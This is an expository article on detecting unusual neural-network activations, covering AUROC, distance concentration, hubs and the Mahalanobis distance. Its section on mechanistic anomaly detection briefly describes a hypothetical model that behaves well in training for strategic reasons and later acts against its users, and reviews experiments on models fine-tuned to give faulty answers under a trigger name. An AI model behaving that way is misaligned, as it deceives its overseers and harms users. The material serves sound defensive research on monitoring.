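# Detecting unusual activations in neural networks with low-dimensional outlier scores

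## Activations, outliers and how a detector is judged

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers as it computes an answer. The people who run such networks often want to know when an input is unlike the data used to build and test the system, and one way to find out is to check whether these internal lists look ordinary. Researchers call the general problem out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The "distribution" is the source of normal data, the reference data are a sample from it, and an OOD input comes from some other source. Much of the difficulty is that each list holds thousands of numbers, which a detector has to reduce to one score.

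### Activation vectors

An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer, or stage of computation, in a network produces for one input. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the standard arrangement for image classifiers. An encoder turns the image into a feature map, a stack of C channels that are each an H × W grid of numbers. Averaging each channel over its grid leaves C numbers, which a final linear layer converts into one score per class. Detectors mostly use this averaged vector, known as the penultimate-layer features. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, it has 2,048 entries, the size used in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022). Averaging discards where in the picture a pattern appeared, and it dilutes any unusual pattern confined to one corner.

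A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, has no such single vector. It works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for every token position, which it revises layer by layer. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a row from a learned table, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) explains. Each layer then makes two additions. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each position on its own. Leaving out normalisation, the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

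$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream because the layers only add to it. They also call it the "hidden state" or "activation vector" (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026).

Each activation vector has 4,096 entries in the Llama models that *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) gives as its example. A 500-token prompt passing through 32 layers produces 16,000 of these vectors, or about 65 million numbers, and anyone building a detector has to choose which to use. A common choice is the vectors at the last token of the prompt, because only at that position can attention draw on the whole text. There is less agreement about which layer to use.

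### What a detector does

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, describe a model that recognises certain kinds of skin lesion but is then given, in a clinic, an image of a different skin condition or one with no lesion at all. An ordinary classifier will still name one of the lesions on its list. A detector is added to the classifier to catch such cases. Its builder fits it on reference data alone, for instance by computing the mean and covariance of the reference activations. The detector then gives each new input $x$ an outlier score $S(x)$ and flags the input when $S(x) \geq \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of nearly 40 detection methods, defines the task in this form. The builder can also use normal data to set the threshold,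 by holding some back and choosing $\lambda$ so that only 5% of the held-back inputs have scores above it.

An outlier detector differs from a probe, which is a small classifier (usually linear) trained on labelled activation vectors. Given a thousand labelled attacks and a thousand labelled ordinary requests, a probe can learn the direction that separates them. A detector is trained on only the ordinary requests, so nobody has to collect examples of attacks or even think of them in advance.

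The price is just as definite. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, recall a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the best possible score is the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)},$$

the probability density of the input under the anomalous source divided by its density under the normal one. No other score catches more anomalies at the same rate of false alarms. Labelled examples of both kinds let a probe approximate this ratio. Reference data can at best supply the denominator, so the designer of an outlier score has to guess the numerator. Every such score is in effect a bet on what anomalies will look like.

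An unusual input is not necessarily harmful, though the two are easy to confuse when the anomalies in an experiment are toxic messages or attacks. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) defines out-of-distribution (OOD) text for language models as text that differs from the reference chosen for deployment, although pretraining may have included plenty of similar text. A polite question in a language missing from the reference data is OOD but harmless, and an insult can be statistically ordinary. The builder also partly decides what counts as normal. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a classifier with a "dog" class, because "dog" is still the right answer.

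An input from a new source may not produce an unusual activation vector. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector on the network's features did barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their activations fell in the same region and no scoring method could separate them.

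### True positives, false positives and AUROC

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. If anomalies are the positive class, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Plotting TPR against FPR over all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly drawn anomaly scores higher than a randomly drawn normal input, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

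Suppose a detector scores 100 normal inputs and 20 anomalies like this:

| Score | Normal inputs | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 20 anomalies and 100 normal inputs form 2,000 pairs. The 15 anomalies at score 4 each outrank 95 normal inputs, giving 1,425 pairs. The four at score 2 each outrank 50, giving another 200, and the last outranks none. The anomaly therefore ranks higher in 1,625 of the 2,000 pairs, for an AUROC of about 0.81.

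Papers often also report FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate reaches 95%. In the example, the threshold must drop to 2 to flag 19 of the 20 anomalies, and the detector then also flags 50 of the 100 normal inputs, so FPR95 is 50%. Some researchers instead count normal inputs as the positive class. They set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, which here means 4, and report the share of anomalies that also pass. For the same detector, this gives an FPR95 of 5 out of 20, or 25%.

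Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers treat normal inputs as the positive class, others treat anomalies as positive, and some never state which they use. Recent papers still differ. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) takes normal inputs as positive, while *What Information Matters?* (2026) takes anomalies. The first version of the *OpenOOD* (2022) benchmark took normal inputs as positive, and its successor takes anomalies. The medical benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) calls OOD images positive but measures FPR95 at the point where 95% of normal images are classified correctly. Read literally, that would fix the false positive rate at 5% for every method, so the reported figure is presumably the share of OOD images accepted as normal. AUROC is safer to compare across papers because it stays the same if the classes are swapped and the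 score is reversed.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector ranks the two groups backwards. Saghir computed nine summary features of a language model's activations on a collection of hateful and ordinary tweets. A linear classifier trained with labels on these features reached an AUROC of 0.644, so the features carried some information about which tweets were hateful. Scoring the same tweets by their distance from the non-hateful reference gave only 0.444, because the hateful tweets tended to be closer to the reference than the ordinary ones.

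A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly in use, for two reasons. First, anomalies may be rare, as *What Information Matters?* warns. At threshold 4 the toy detector has a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 5%. On 100,000 inputs of which 100 are anomalous, it catches 75 anomalies and raises 4,995 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 68 is real. Second, a deployed system needs a single threshold for all kinds of anomaly, whereas benchmarks often pick a new one for each test set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues fixed a single threshold for ODIN, a detector based on a classifier's output probabilities, so that it flagged 5% of normal images. It then missed about 4% of the anomalies in one test set, 11% in another and 51% in a third. The third set consisted of photographs of house numbers, and ODIN's AUROC on it was 0.90.

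### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The other motive for these detectors comes from AI safety. In November 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in the post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model internally represents as true when its outputs may not be trustworthy.) In his example, a model predicts what several cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In all the trusted training cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. When a thief tampers with the cameras, the model again predicts a picture of a diamond, but for a different reason, and the aim is to detect that difference.

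The model and some property of its output together define a function $f$. On trusted data, $f(x)$ varies around its mean for certain normal reasons. For a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ those same reasons explain. The method therefore looks for unusual reasons behind an output rather than unusual inputs. Christiano notes that a model may handle an innocuous input anomalously, or handle a real outlier in the normal way. He hoped the method would also catch a model that behaves well in training for strategic reasons and later acts against its users, because a different mechanism would produce the later behavior.

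Defining a "reason" is the hard part. In a later post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher writes that nobody at ARC had anything near a working algorithm, and doubts that a detector will avoid flagging harmless novelty. For example, if a burglar arrives with a swarm of nanobots and the AI saves the diamond with its own nanobots, the diamond is safe, but for a reason unlike any in the trusted data.

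Experimenters have used unusual activation vectors as a proxy for unusual mechanisms. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They fitted a detector only on Alice's easy questions, using the outputs of probes at every layer as its coordinates. The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of 0.95.

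That number looks less impressive in light of *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025). Every trusted prompt in the original data contained the name Alice, so a detector could identify anomalies from the absence of that name alone. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for trusted prompts and 16 for anomalous ones, then tested the detector on names it had not been given before. On Mistral 7B, the performance of a distance-based detector on the activations fell or stayed the same on all but one dataset. In their wider experiments, no detector worked for all models and tasks, and on Llama 3.1 8B the average AUROC was below 0.8 on every dataset outside arithmetic. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* also tested methods designed to track the model's mechanism more closely, and none consistently beat baselines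 that use only activations. How best to score a plain activation vector therefore matters as much for the safety application as for image classifiers.

### One distance or many small scores

Detectors usually use a full-dimensional score, especially the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the reference mean after rescaling by the covariance of all its entries. On four image networks, Li and colleagues compared this distance over all features with the same distance over a few dozen to a few hundred directions, chosen using the anomalies themselves. Restricting the directions raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. The anomalies evidently showed up in a small part of the space, and the remaining dimensions mostly added noise. A real detector cannot choose directions this way because it has no anomalies to choose with, and the 32 directions that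 worked best for one set of anomalies made detection of two others worse.

A detector can avoid this choice by scoring every coordinate separately, or many small groups of coordinates, and combining the results. A strong deviation in a few coordinates then still counts, wherever it occurs. But this approach may miss unusual relations between coordinates, since each entry of a vector can be ordinary while the combination is very unusual. There may be no approach that is best in every case. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best-performing family of scores varies with the geometry of the features a network has learned. The question is when a single distance over all dimensions detects unusual activations better than many small scores combined.

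## Why distances lose contrast in high dimensions

Under a certain condition, any two points in a space with thousands of dimensions tend to be about equally far apart. Researchers call this effect distance concentration, or loss of distance contrast. It is the basis of a common objection to scoring an activation vector by one distance over all its coordinates, since an anomaly can hardly stand out if the distances are all nearly the same. But activations may not meet the condition, and even if they do, a distance can still rank anomalies above normal inputs.

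### When the nearest and farthest points become equally far

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, asked when it makes sense to search a database for the item most similar to a query. Take a query point and $n$ data points, and let $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ be the distances from the query to the nearest and the farthest of them. The relative contrast is

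$$\frac{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}{D_{\min}}.$$

A contrast of 3 means the farthest point is four times as far away as the nearest. When the contrast is near 0, a little noise in the data can change which point is nearest.

Now write $D_d$ for the distance from the query to a random data point in $d$ dimensions. The theorem has a single condition, which must hold for some positive power $p$ (usually 2, for convenience). If

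$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(D_d^{\,p})}{\left(\mathbb{E}[D_d^{\,p}]\right)^2}\to 0 \quad\text{as } d\to\infty,$$

then for every $\varepsilon>0$, however small, the probability that $D_{\max}\le(1+\varepsilon)D_{\min}$ tends to 1.

To prove this, we divide each $D_d^{\,p}$ by its mean. The resulting ratio has mean 1 and, by the condition, a variance that shrinks to zero, so it converges to 1. Since the number of points is fixed, all $n$ ratios converge together, including the smallest and the largest, so the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest also converges to 1. The argument requires only that the spread of the distances become negligible relative to their size, so it does not depend on geometry.

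Independent coordinates satisfy the condition. Let $z$ be a vector of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The square of one such number has mean 1 and variance 2. Adding $d$ of them gives a squared length $\lVert z\rVert^2$ with mean $d$ and variance $2d$, and therefore a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. Relative to the mean, the spread is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2d}}{d}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}.$$

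| Dimension $d$ | Mean squared length | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.3 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 200 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 90.5 | 0.022 |

The distance between two such vectors behaves the same way, because their difference is also a Gaussian vector, larger by a factor of $\sqrt 2$. At 4,096 dimensions, the width of the Llama activations mentioned earlier, vectors have an average length of about 64, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Among 10,000 vectors, the longest would be about 9% longer than the shortest.

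Distances can lose most of their contrast within 20 dimensions. Beyer and colleagues simulated a million points with independent, uniformly distributed coordinates. In one dimension, the farthest point was roughly ten million times as far from the query point as the nearest, but in 20 dimensions it was only four times as far.

### Shared structure preserves contrast

Beyer and colleagues also described data to which their theorem does not apply. If every point has equal coordinates, the data lie on a diagonal line, and adding coordinates doesn't change which point is nearest. They also generated points in up to 100 dimensions, each from two random numbers, and contrast stayed about the same as for ordinary two-dimensional data.

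Distances can lose contrast even when all the coordinates are correlated. In another of their examples, each coordinate is half the previous one plus fresh noise, so every coordinate is correlated with every other. Contrast still fell almost as fast as for independent coordinates, because the correlation fades along the chain and coordinates far apart in it behave almost independently.

In *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbour’ Meaningful: A Converse Theorem and Implications*, Durrant and Kabán (2009) proved the converse of the theorem: if the nearest and farthest distances become equal, the relative variance must go to zero, provided the sample is large enough for the average to fall between its smallest and largest values. Contrast therefore survives whenever the relative variance stays above some positive level.

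They then worked out when this happens for data with a common cause. In the simplest version, one hidden factor $y$ influences the coordinates, and each coordinate has its own noise:

$$x_i=a_i\,y+\delta_i .$$

As the number of coordinates grows, the relative variance of the squared length tends to

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y^2)}{\left(\mathbb{E}[y^2]+\dfrac{\sum_i \mathbb{E}[\delta_i^2]}{\sum_i a_i^2}\right)^2}.$$

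Suppose that the factor and the noise are both standard Gaussian, and that $a_i$ is 1 for coordinates that carry the factor and 0 for the rest. If every coordinate carries the factor, the relative spread settles at 0.71 as the number of coordinates grows, which is the same spread as for four independent coordinates. If one coordinate in ten carries it, the spread settles at 0.13, and if one in a hundred does, at 0.014. The spread stays above zero in each case because the number of coordinates carrying the factor grows in proportion to the total.

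Distances can keep their contrast even when the data have many hidden factors. In one of Durrant and Kabán's simulations, the number of factors grew with the number of coordinates, but contrast survived because the factors influenced overlapping sets of coordinates. Contrast vanished when the factors were independent and acted along perpendicular directions, which left too little correlation between coordinates.

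The same paper reports a similar difference in real data. In a set of tumour gene measurements with 9,857 coordinates, half of the other samples were within 1.67 times the squared distance to the nearest neighbour, whichever sample the distances were measured from. Distances between conference papers, represented by 13,649 word features, were much more spread out. The comparison is not entirely fair because there were 25 tumour samples and 1,740 papers, and a larger collection by itself brings the nearest neighbour closer. It still shows that the number of coordinates alone does not determine contrast.

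### The intrinsic dimension of activations

For Gaussian data there is an exact replacement for $d$. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ be the variances along the principal directions, the uncorrelated directions in which the data vary. The squared distance from the mean has expected value $\sum_i\lambda_i$ and variance $2\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, so its relative spread is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{d_{\text{eff}}}},\qquad d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

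Suppose that 20 directions share 90% of the variance equally and the other 4,076 share the remaining 10%. The effective dimension is then about 25, and the relative spread is 0.28 instead of 0.022. Even when contrast vanishes in the limit, it can remain high at the dimensions used in practice. Beyer and colleagues give an example of this in which the $i$-th coordinate has variance $1/i$. At 4,096 coordinates, the effective dimension is only about 48.

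This formula counts straight directions, but activations may lie near a curved surface, which can bend through many directions while having few dimensions of its own. Intrinsic dimension is a more general notion. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) defines it as the smallest number of parameters that describes the data without losing much information.

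Most estimates of intrinsic dimension come from distances between neighbours. In $D$ dimensions, the number of points within a radius $r$ grows roughly as $r^D$. Enclosing twice as many points therefore means multiplying the radius by about $2^{1/D}$, an increase of 41% in two dimensions and 3.5% in 20. An estimator measures how quickly distances grow as more neighbours are included and solves for $D$.

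Intrinsic dimension estimates for language-model activations are small. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak values of about 19 to 22, or 1–3% of the available dimensions, in six models whose activation vectors have 768 to 2,048 entries. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025), most estimates fall between 5 and 38 for models whose vectors have 768 to 4,096 entries. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension of LLM representations* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports values orders of magnitude below the number of entries, with a peak in the middle layers.

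The exact figures are less reliable than the general finding. Osman and colleagues first estimated a higher dimension for nouns than for prepositions in Qwen3-8B, a model with 4,096 entries per vector. That sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and about 43 different prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind and 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

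The reversal occurs because vectors for the same word in different contexts form a cluster. An estimator that uses fewer neighbours than there are examples of a word measures the spread within one cluster, while one that uses more measures how the clusters of different words are arranged. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) raises a more basic doubt. Osman and colleagues summarise its result as showing that common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of a representation at all.

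So we can't safely conclude that a model's activations really have 20 dimensions. But because they are strongly correlated and clustered, the last row of the table above, which assumes 4,096 independent coordinates, poorly predicts the ordinary Euclidean distances between them. It is more accurate for the Mahalanobis distance, because rescaling by the full covariance gives every direction the same variance, including thousands of directions in which the activations barely vary. For Gaussian data, the squared Mahalanobis distance has mean $d$ and variance $2d$, exactly as in the table, however strongly the original coordinates were correlated.

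### Three different problems with one name

Richard Bellman introduced the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in 1961 while writing about functions of many variables. People now use it for concentration, for irrelevant dimensions that obscure a signal, and for having too few samples to fill the space. These problems have different causes, and a fix for one may not help with another.

The shortage of samples is the easiest problem to see. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, imagine estimating a distribution by dividing each coordinate into ten bins. Two coordinates give 100 cells, but 100 coordinates give $10^{100}$, so almost every cell would be empty in any data set that could exist. Simpler summaries need fewer samples but still many. A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates, for example, has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate.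 More reference data reduce the shortage but do not prevent distances from concentrating, since Beyer's theorem holds for any fixed number of points.

Concentration and irrelevant dimensions are harder to tell apart, because both appear as dimensions are added. We can separate them with a calculation on the Gaussian vectors from before. Suppose a detector scores each vector by its squared distance from the mean. One kind of anomaly has 5 added to a single entry, and another has 0.5 added to every entry, a change too small to notice in any entry alone. The table gives the average rise in the score for each, measured in standard deviations of the normal scores.

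| Dimension $d$ | 5 added to one entry | 0.5 added to every entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 4,096 | 0.28 | 11.3 |

The normal scores concentrate equally in both columns. The sparse anomaly, which affects one entry, becomes harder to detect as $d$ grows because it always adds 25 to the score, while the noise from the unaffected entries grows as $\sqrt{2d}$. Its AUROC falls from about 0.98 at 20 dimensions to 0.80 at 200 and 0.58 at 4,096. The dense anomaly, which affects every entry, adds $d/4$, which grows faster than the noise.

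At 4,096 dimensions, the dense anomaly is only about 12% farther from the mean than a normal vector, so the relative contrast is poor. But normal vectors' distances from the mean vary by only about 1%, so the detector separates the anomaly from normal vectors almost perfectly. Concentration helps here because it makes normal distances so predictable that a small excess is easy to detect.

Zimek and colleagues make this argument in general terms. In their view the concentration effect "per se is not the main problem", and an outlier that deviates in every coordinate becomes more pronounced as dimensions are added. To show the effect of irrelevant coordinates, they drew 100,000 Gaussian points in 100 dimensions and added one outlier, which they placed two standard deviations from the mean in some coordinates and gave ordinary random values in the rest. They scored points with the local outlier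 factor, which compares how densely points surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours.

When 100 coordinates deviate, the outlier's squared distance from the mean is about 21 standard deviations above the average for normal points. With ten deviating coordinates it is about two above, and with one it is 0.2. The total number of dimensions is the same in all three cases, so only the share of informative dimensions can explain the difference.

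Clustered data are a more realistic test. In *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010) generated 10,000 points in 100 clusters, with between 10 and 640 coordinates. For each query point, they used AUROC to measure how well distance ranked the other members of its cluster ahead of all other points. Adding coordinates reduced relative contrast, whether or not they helped distinguish the clusters. Ranking quality depended mainly on the number of informative coordinates, and could improve with dimension when there were enough of them. When only 10 of 640 coordinates were informative, the average AUROC stayed below 0.6, even when the plain distance was replaced with a measure of how many near neighbours two points share, which had improved the ranking in easier cases.

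Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022) later proved, in *The Curse Revisited*, when noise hides which of two points is nearer. In their setting, $x$ is closer to $y$ than to $z$ before independent noise is added to every coordinate of all three points. The noise in the difference between the two squared distances grows as $\sqrt d$, as in the calculation above. The probability that $y$ still appears nearer tends to 1 if the true difference grows faster than $\sqrt d$, and to one half, no better than chance, if it grows more slowly.

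Vandaele and colleagues checked this in simulations with up to 10,000 dimensions. Relative contrast went to zero on both sides of the boundary, so we can't tell from low contrast whether the neighbours are right. They add that the result is difficult to apply to real data because people may not know whether some features are irrelevant.

The problem is worse in anomaly detection because which coordinates are relevant depends on the anomaly, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues. A coordinate that carries no information about one attack may be the only one that reveals another.

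Concentration makes it harder to set a threshold in practice. Zimek and colleagues point out that distances may still rank points well when their values are almost identical. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it does not reflect this problem. A fixed cutoff depends on the values, and one chosen for 50 coordinates is useless for 500. Setting the cutoff from held-back normal data, as described earlier, avoids part of this problem, but any later drift in the normal distances then matters more. For example, a 3% increase in the length of 4,096-dimensional Gaussian vectors is nearly three standard deviations of that length.

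### Hubs and anti-hubs

High dimension also affects detectors that compare an input with its nearest reference points. Let $N_k(x)$ be the number of points in a data set that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. Its average over the data set is always $k$. In low dimensions most points have a value near this average, but in high dimensions a few points, called hubs, are near neighbours of very many others, while a large number of points, called anti-hubs, are near neighbours of few or none.

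Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2009), in *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data*, traced hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of many others, to small differences in points' distances from the centre. They drew 10,000 uniform random points and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another. The correlation between this count and distance from the mean was −0.02 in three dimensions, −0.80 in 20 and −0.87 in 100, so in high dimensions the points nearest the centre tended to be hubs.

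The reason is visible in the formula for the squared distance between a point $x$ and a query $q$, with the mean of the data at the origin:

$$\lVert x-q\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert q\rVert^2-2\,x\cdot q .$$

For a given query, $\lVert q\rVert^2$ is the same for every candidate neighbour, so the ranking depends only on $x\cdot q$ and $\lVert x\rVert^2$. In two or three dimensions, a query near the edge has neighbours that lie in almost the same direction, and $x\cdot q$ decides which are nearest. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so hardly any point lies in the same direction as the query, and $\lVert x\rVert^2$ has much more influence on the ranking. A point with a slightly smaller $\lVert x\rVert^2$ therefore tends to rank closer to every query.

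Radovanović and colleagues found hubs in real data too. Across 50 data sets, the skewness of $N_{10}$ had a correlation of 0.80 with estimated intrinsic dimension and 0.62 with the number of coordinates. They also shuffled the values within each coordinate, which keeps each coordinate's distribution but destroys the relations between coordinates. In one data set of handwritten digits with 216 coordinates, this raised the skewness from 0.8 to 5.5. Correlation between coordinates had evidently been reducing the skewness, just as it reduces concentration. Where the data formed clusters, the hubs tended to be near the centres of their own clusters rather than near the overall mean.

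Hubs and anti-hubs bias outlier scores. A common score is the distance from an input to its $k$-th nearest reference point. Anti-hubs are far from everything, so they receive high scores, although many are ordinary draws from the normal distribution that happen to be slightly farther out. Radovanović and colleagues conclude that high-dimensional data should contain such outliers even when nothing is wrong with any of the points. Hubs are rare, and in that sense unusual, but their central position gives them low scores.

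Language-model activations show the same pattern. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) examined last-layer vectors from five models for three collections of 50,000 text fragments. Euclidean distances between the vectors were only partly concentrated. Almost none were close to zero, but they varied more than distances between independent Gaussian vectors. Hubs still appeared, and they were near neighbours of texts unrelated to them in meaning.

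Hubs can form even when distances do not concentrate. Nielsen and colleagues compared the vectors that represent output vocabulary items within each of five models. In three of the models, distances did not concentrate but hubs still appeared, many of them junk such as long runs of symbols. They recommend correcting for hubs whenever a model's internal vectors are compared by Euclidean distance. Without that correction, a neighbour-based detector may partly measure how far an input lies from the centre of the reference data.

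## Distances that use every dimension at once

To compute an activation's Mahalanobis distance, we need only the mean and covariance matrix of the reference data. The squared distance is a sum of one-dimensional scores, one for each principal component of that data, so we can compare it term by term with methods that score features separately.

### Computing the distance

Take $n$ reference activation vectors $z_1,\dots,z_n$ with $d$ entries each. Their mean and covariance are

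$$\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top .$$

The covariance $\Sigma$ is a $d\times d$ matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry, and the other positions hold the covariance of each pair of entries. The builder inverts it once. The outlier score of a new vector $z$ is then its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean,

$$M(z)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

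Most papers leave out the square root, which would not change the ranking.

Suppose a vector has two entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.05 for $(1,1)$ and 20 for $(1,-1)$, because the two entries usually rise and fall together in the reference data.

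Ranking inputs by this distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under a Gaussian distribution fitted to the reference data. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021), a study of linguistic anomalies in a language model's layers, derives the link from the Gaussian density:

$$-\log p(z)=\tfrac12 M(z)+\text{constant}.$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma from the first section implies that the Mahalanobis distance is the best possible score if normal activations are Gaussian and anomalies are spread evenly over the space. Real anomalies are not spread evenly, and several of the fixes below amount to better guesses about where they fall.

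Activations from an image classifier usually form one cluster per class, and a single overall mean may lie between the clusters, where there are few normal vectors. In 2018 Lee and colleagues gave each class its own mean and let all the classes share one covariance. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, set out the steps. The builder computes a mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$, subtracts from every reference vector the mean of its own class, and computes one covariance $\Sigma$ from all the differences. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

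$$S(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

Lee and colleagues took the idea from the form of the classifier. If each class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the probability of class $c$ given $z$ depends on $(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$. When this is expanded, the term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The remaining terms are linear in $z$, like a network's final layer. The final layer is therefore consistent with Gaussian classes but doesn't prove that the classes are Gaussian. Kamoi and Kobayashi point out that activations tend to spread out from the origin in a different direction for each class, which contradicts the assumption of a shared covariance, and they set out to explain why the score works anyway.

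### A sum of squared z-scores

Any covariance matrix has $d$ perpendicular principal axes. Let $u_i$ be the unit vector along axis $i$, and $\lambda_i$ the variance of the reference data along it, with the largest variance first. Write $y_i=u_i^\top(z-\mu)$ for the position of the new vector along that axis. Then

$$M(z)=\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}=\sum_{i=1}^d\left(\frac{y_i}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}\right)^2 .$$

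Each term is the square of a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between the vector and the mean along one axis. In the example with two entries, the axes are the two diagonals, and the reference variance is 1.9 along the one through $(1,1)$ and 0.1 along the one through $(1,-1)$. Each vector has $y^2=2$ on its own diagonal and 0 on the other, so dividing 2 by 1.9 and by 0.1 gives the distances above.

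The squared Mahalanobis distance adds the squared z-scores along all the principal axes of the reference data, with equal weight. Other methods can use different axes, such as the network's own coordinates, keep only some of the axes, or take the largest score instead of the sum. The squared Euclidean distance from the mean adds the same scores weighted by variance, $\sum_i\lambda_i\,(y_i^2/\lambda_i)$, where $y_i$ is the centered coordinate along axis $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along that axis. A few high-variance axes then supply most of the score.

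Each term of $M$ averages exactly 1 over the reference data, whatever the shape of the distribution, so low-variance axes count as much as high-variance ones in a normal input's score.

### What small variances add

Dividing by a small variance makes the score very sensitive to small shifts. If the reference data have a standard deviation of 0.01 along some axis, a shift of 0.05 adds 25 to the score. The same shift along an axis with a standard deviation of 1 adds 0.0025.

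Kamoi and Kobayashi tested whether this sensitivity explains the success of the score. They used a ResNet image classifier with 512 activations in its last layer before the output, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A classifier that used only the first nine principal components identified 94.1% of the images correctly, the same as with all 512. The low-variance components, 10 to 512, were nearly useless for telling the classes apart. A classifier that used only those identified 20.5% correctly, while guessing would give 10%.

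Components 10 to 512 were useful for detecting anomalies. When the anomalies were photographs of house numbers, the distance from the overall mean had an AUROC of 93.94% over these components and 93.92% over all components. With class means instead of the overall mean, components 10 to 512 reached 94.05%, while the first nine alone reached 88.09%, slightly below the Euclidean distance at 89.33%. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the Mahalanobis distance relies mainly on information that the classifier ignores. As further support, they combined their distance with the score of ODIN, the detector based on output probabilities. On a DenseNet, another image network, the AUROC for house numbers was 95.5% for ODIN alone, 97.7% for their distance alone and 99.4% for the two combined.

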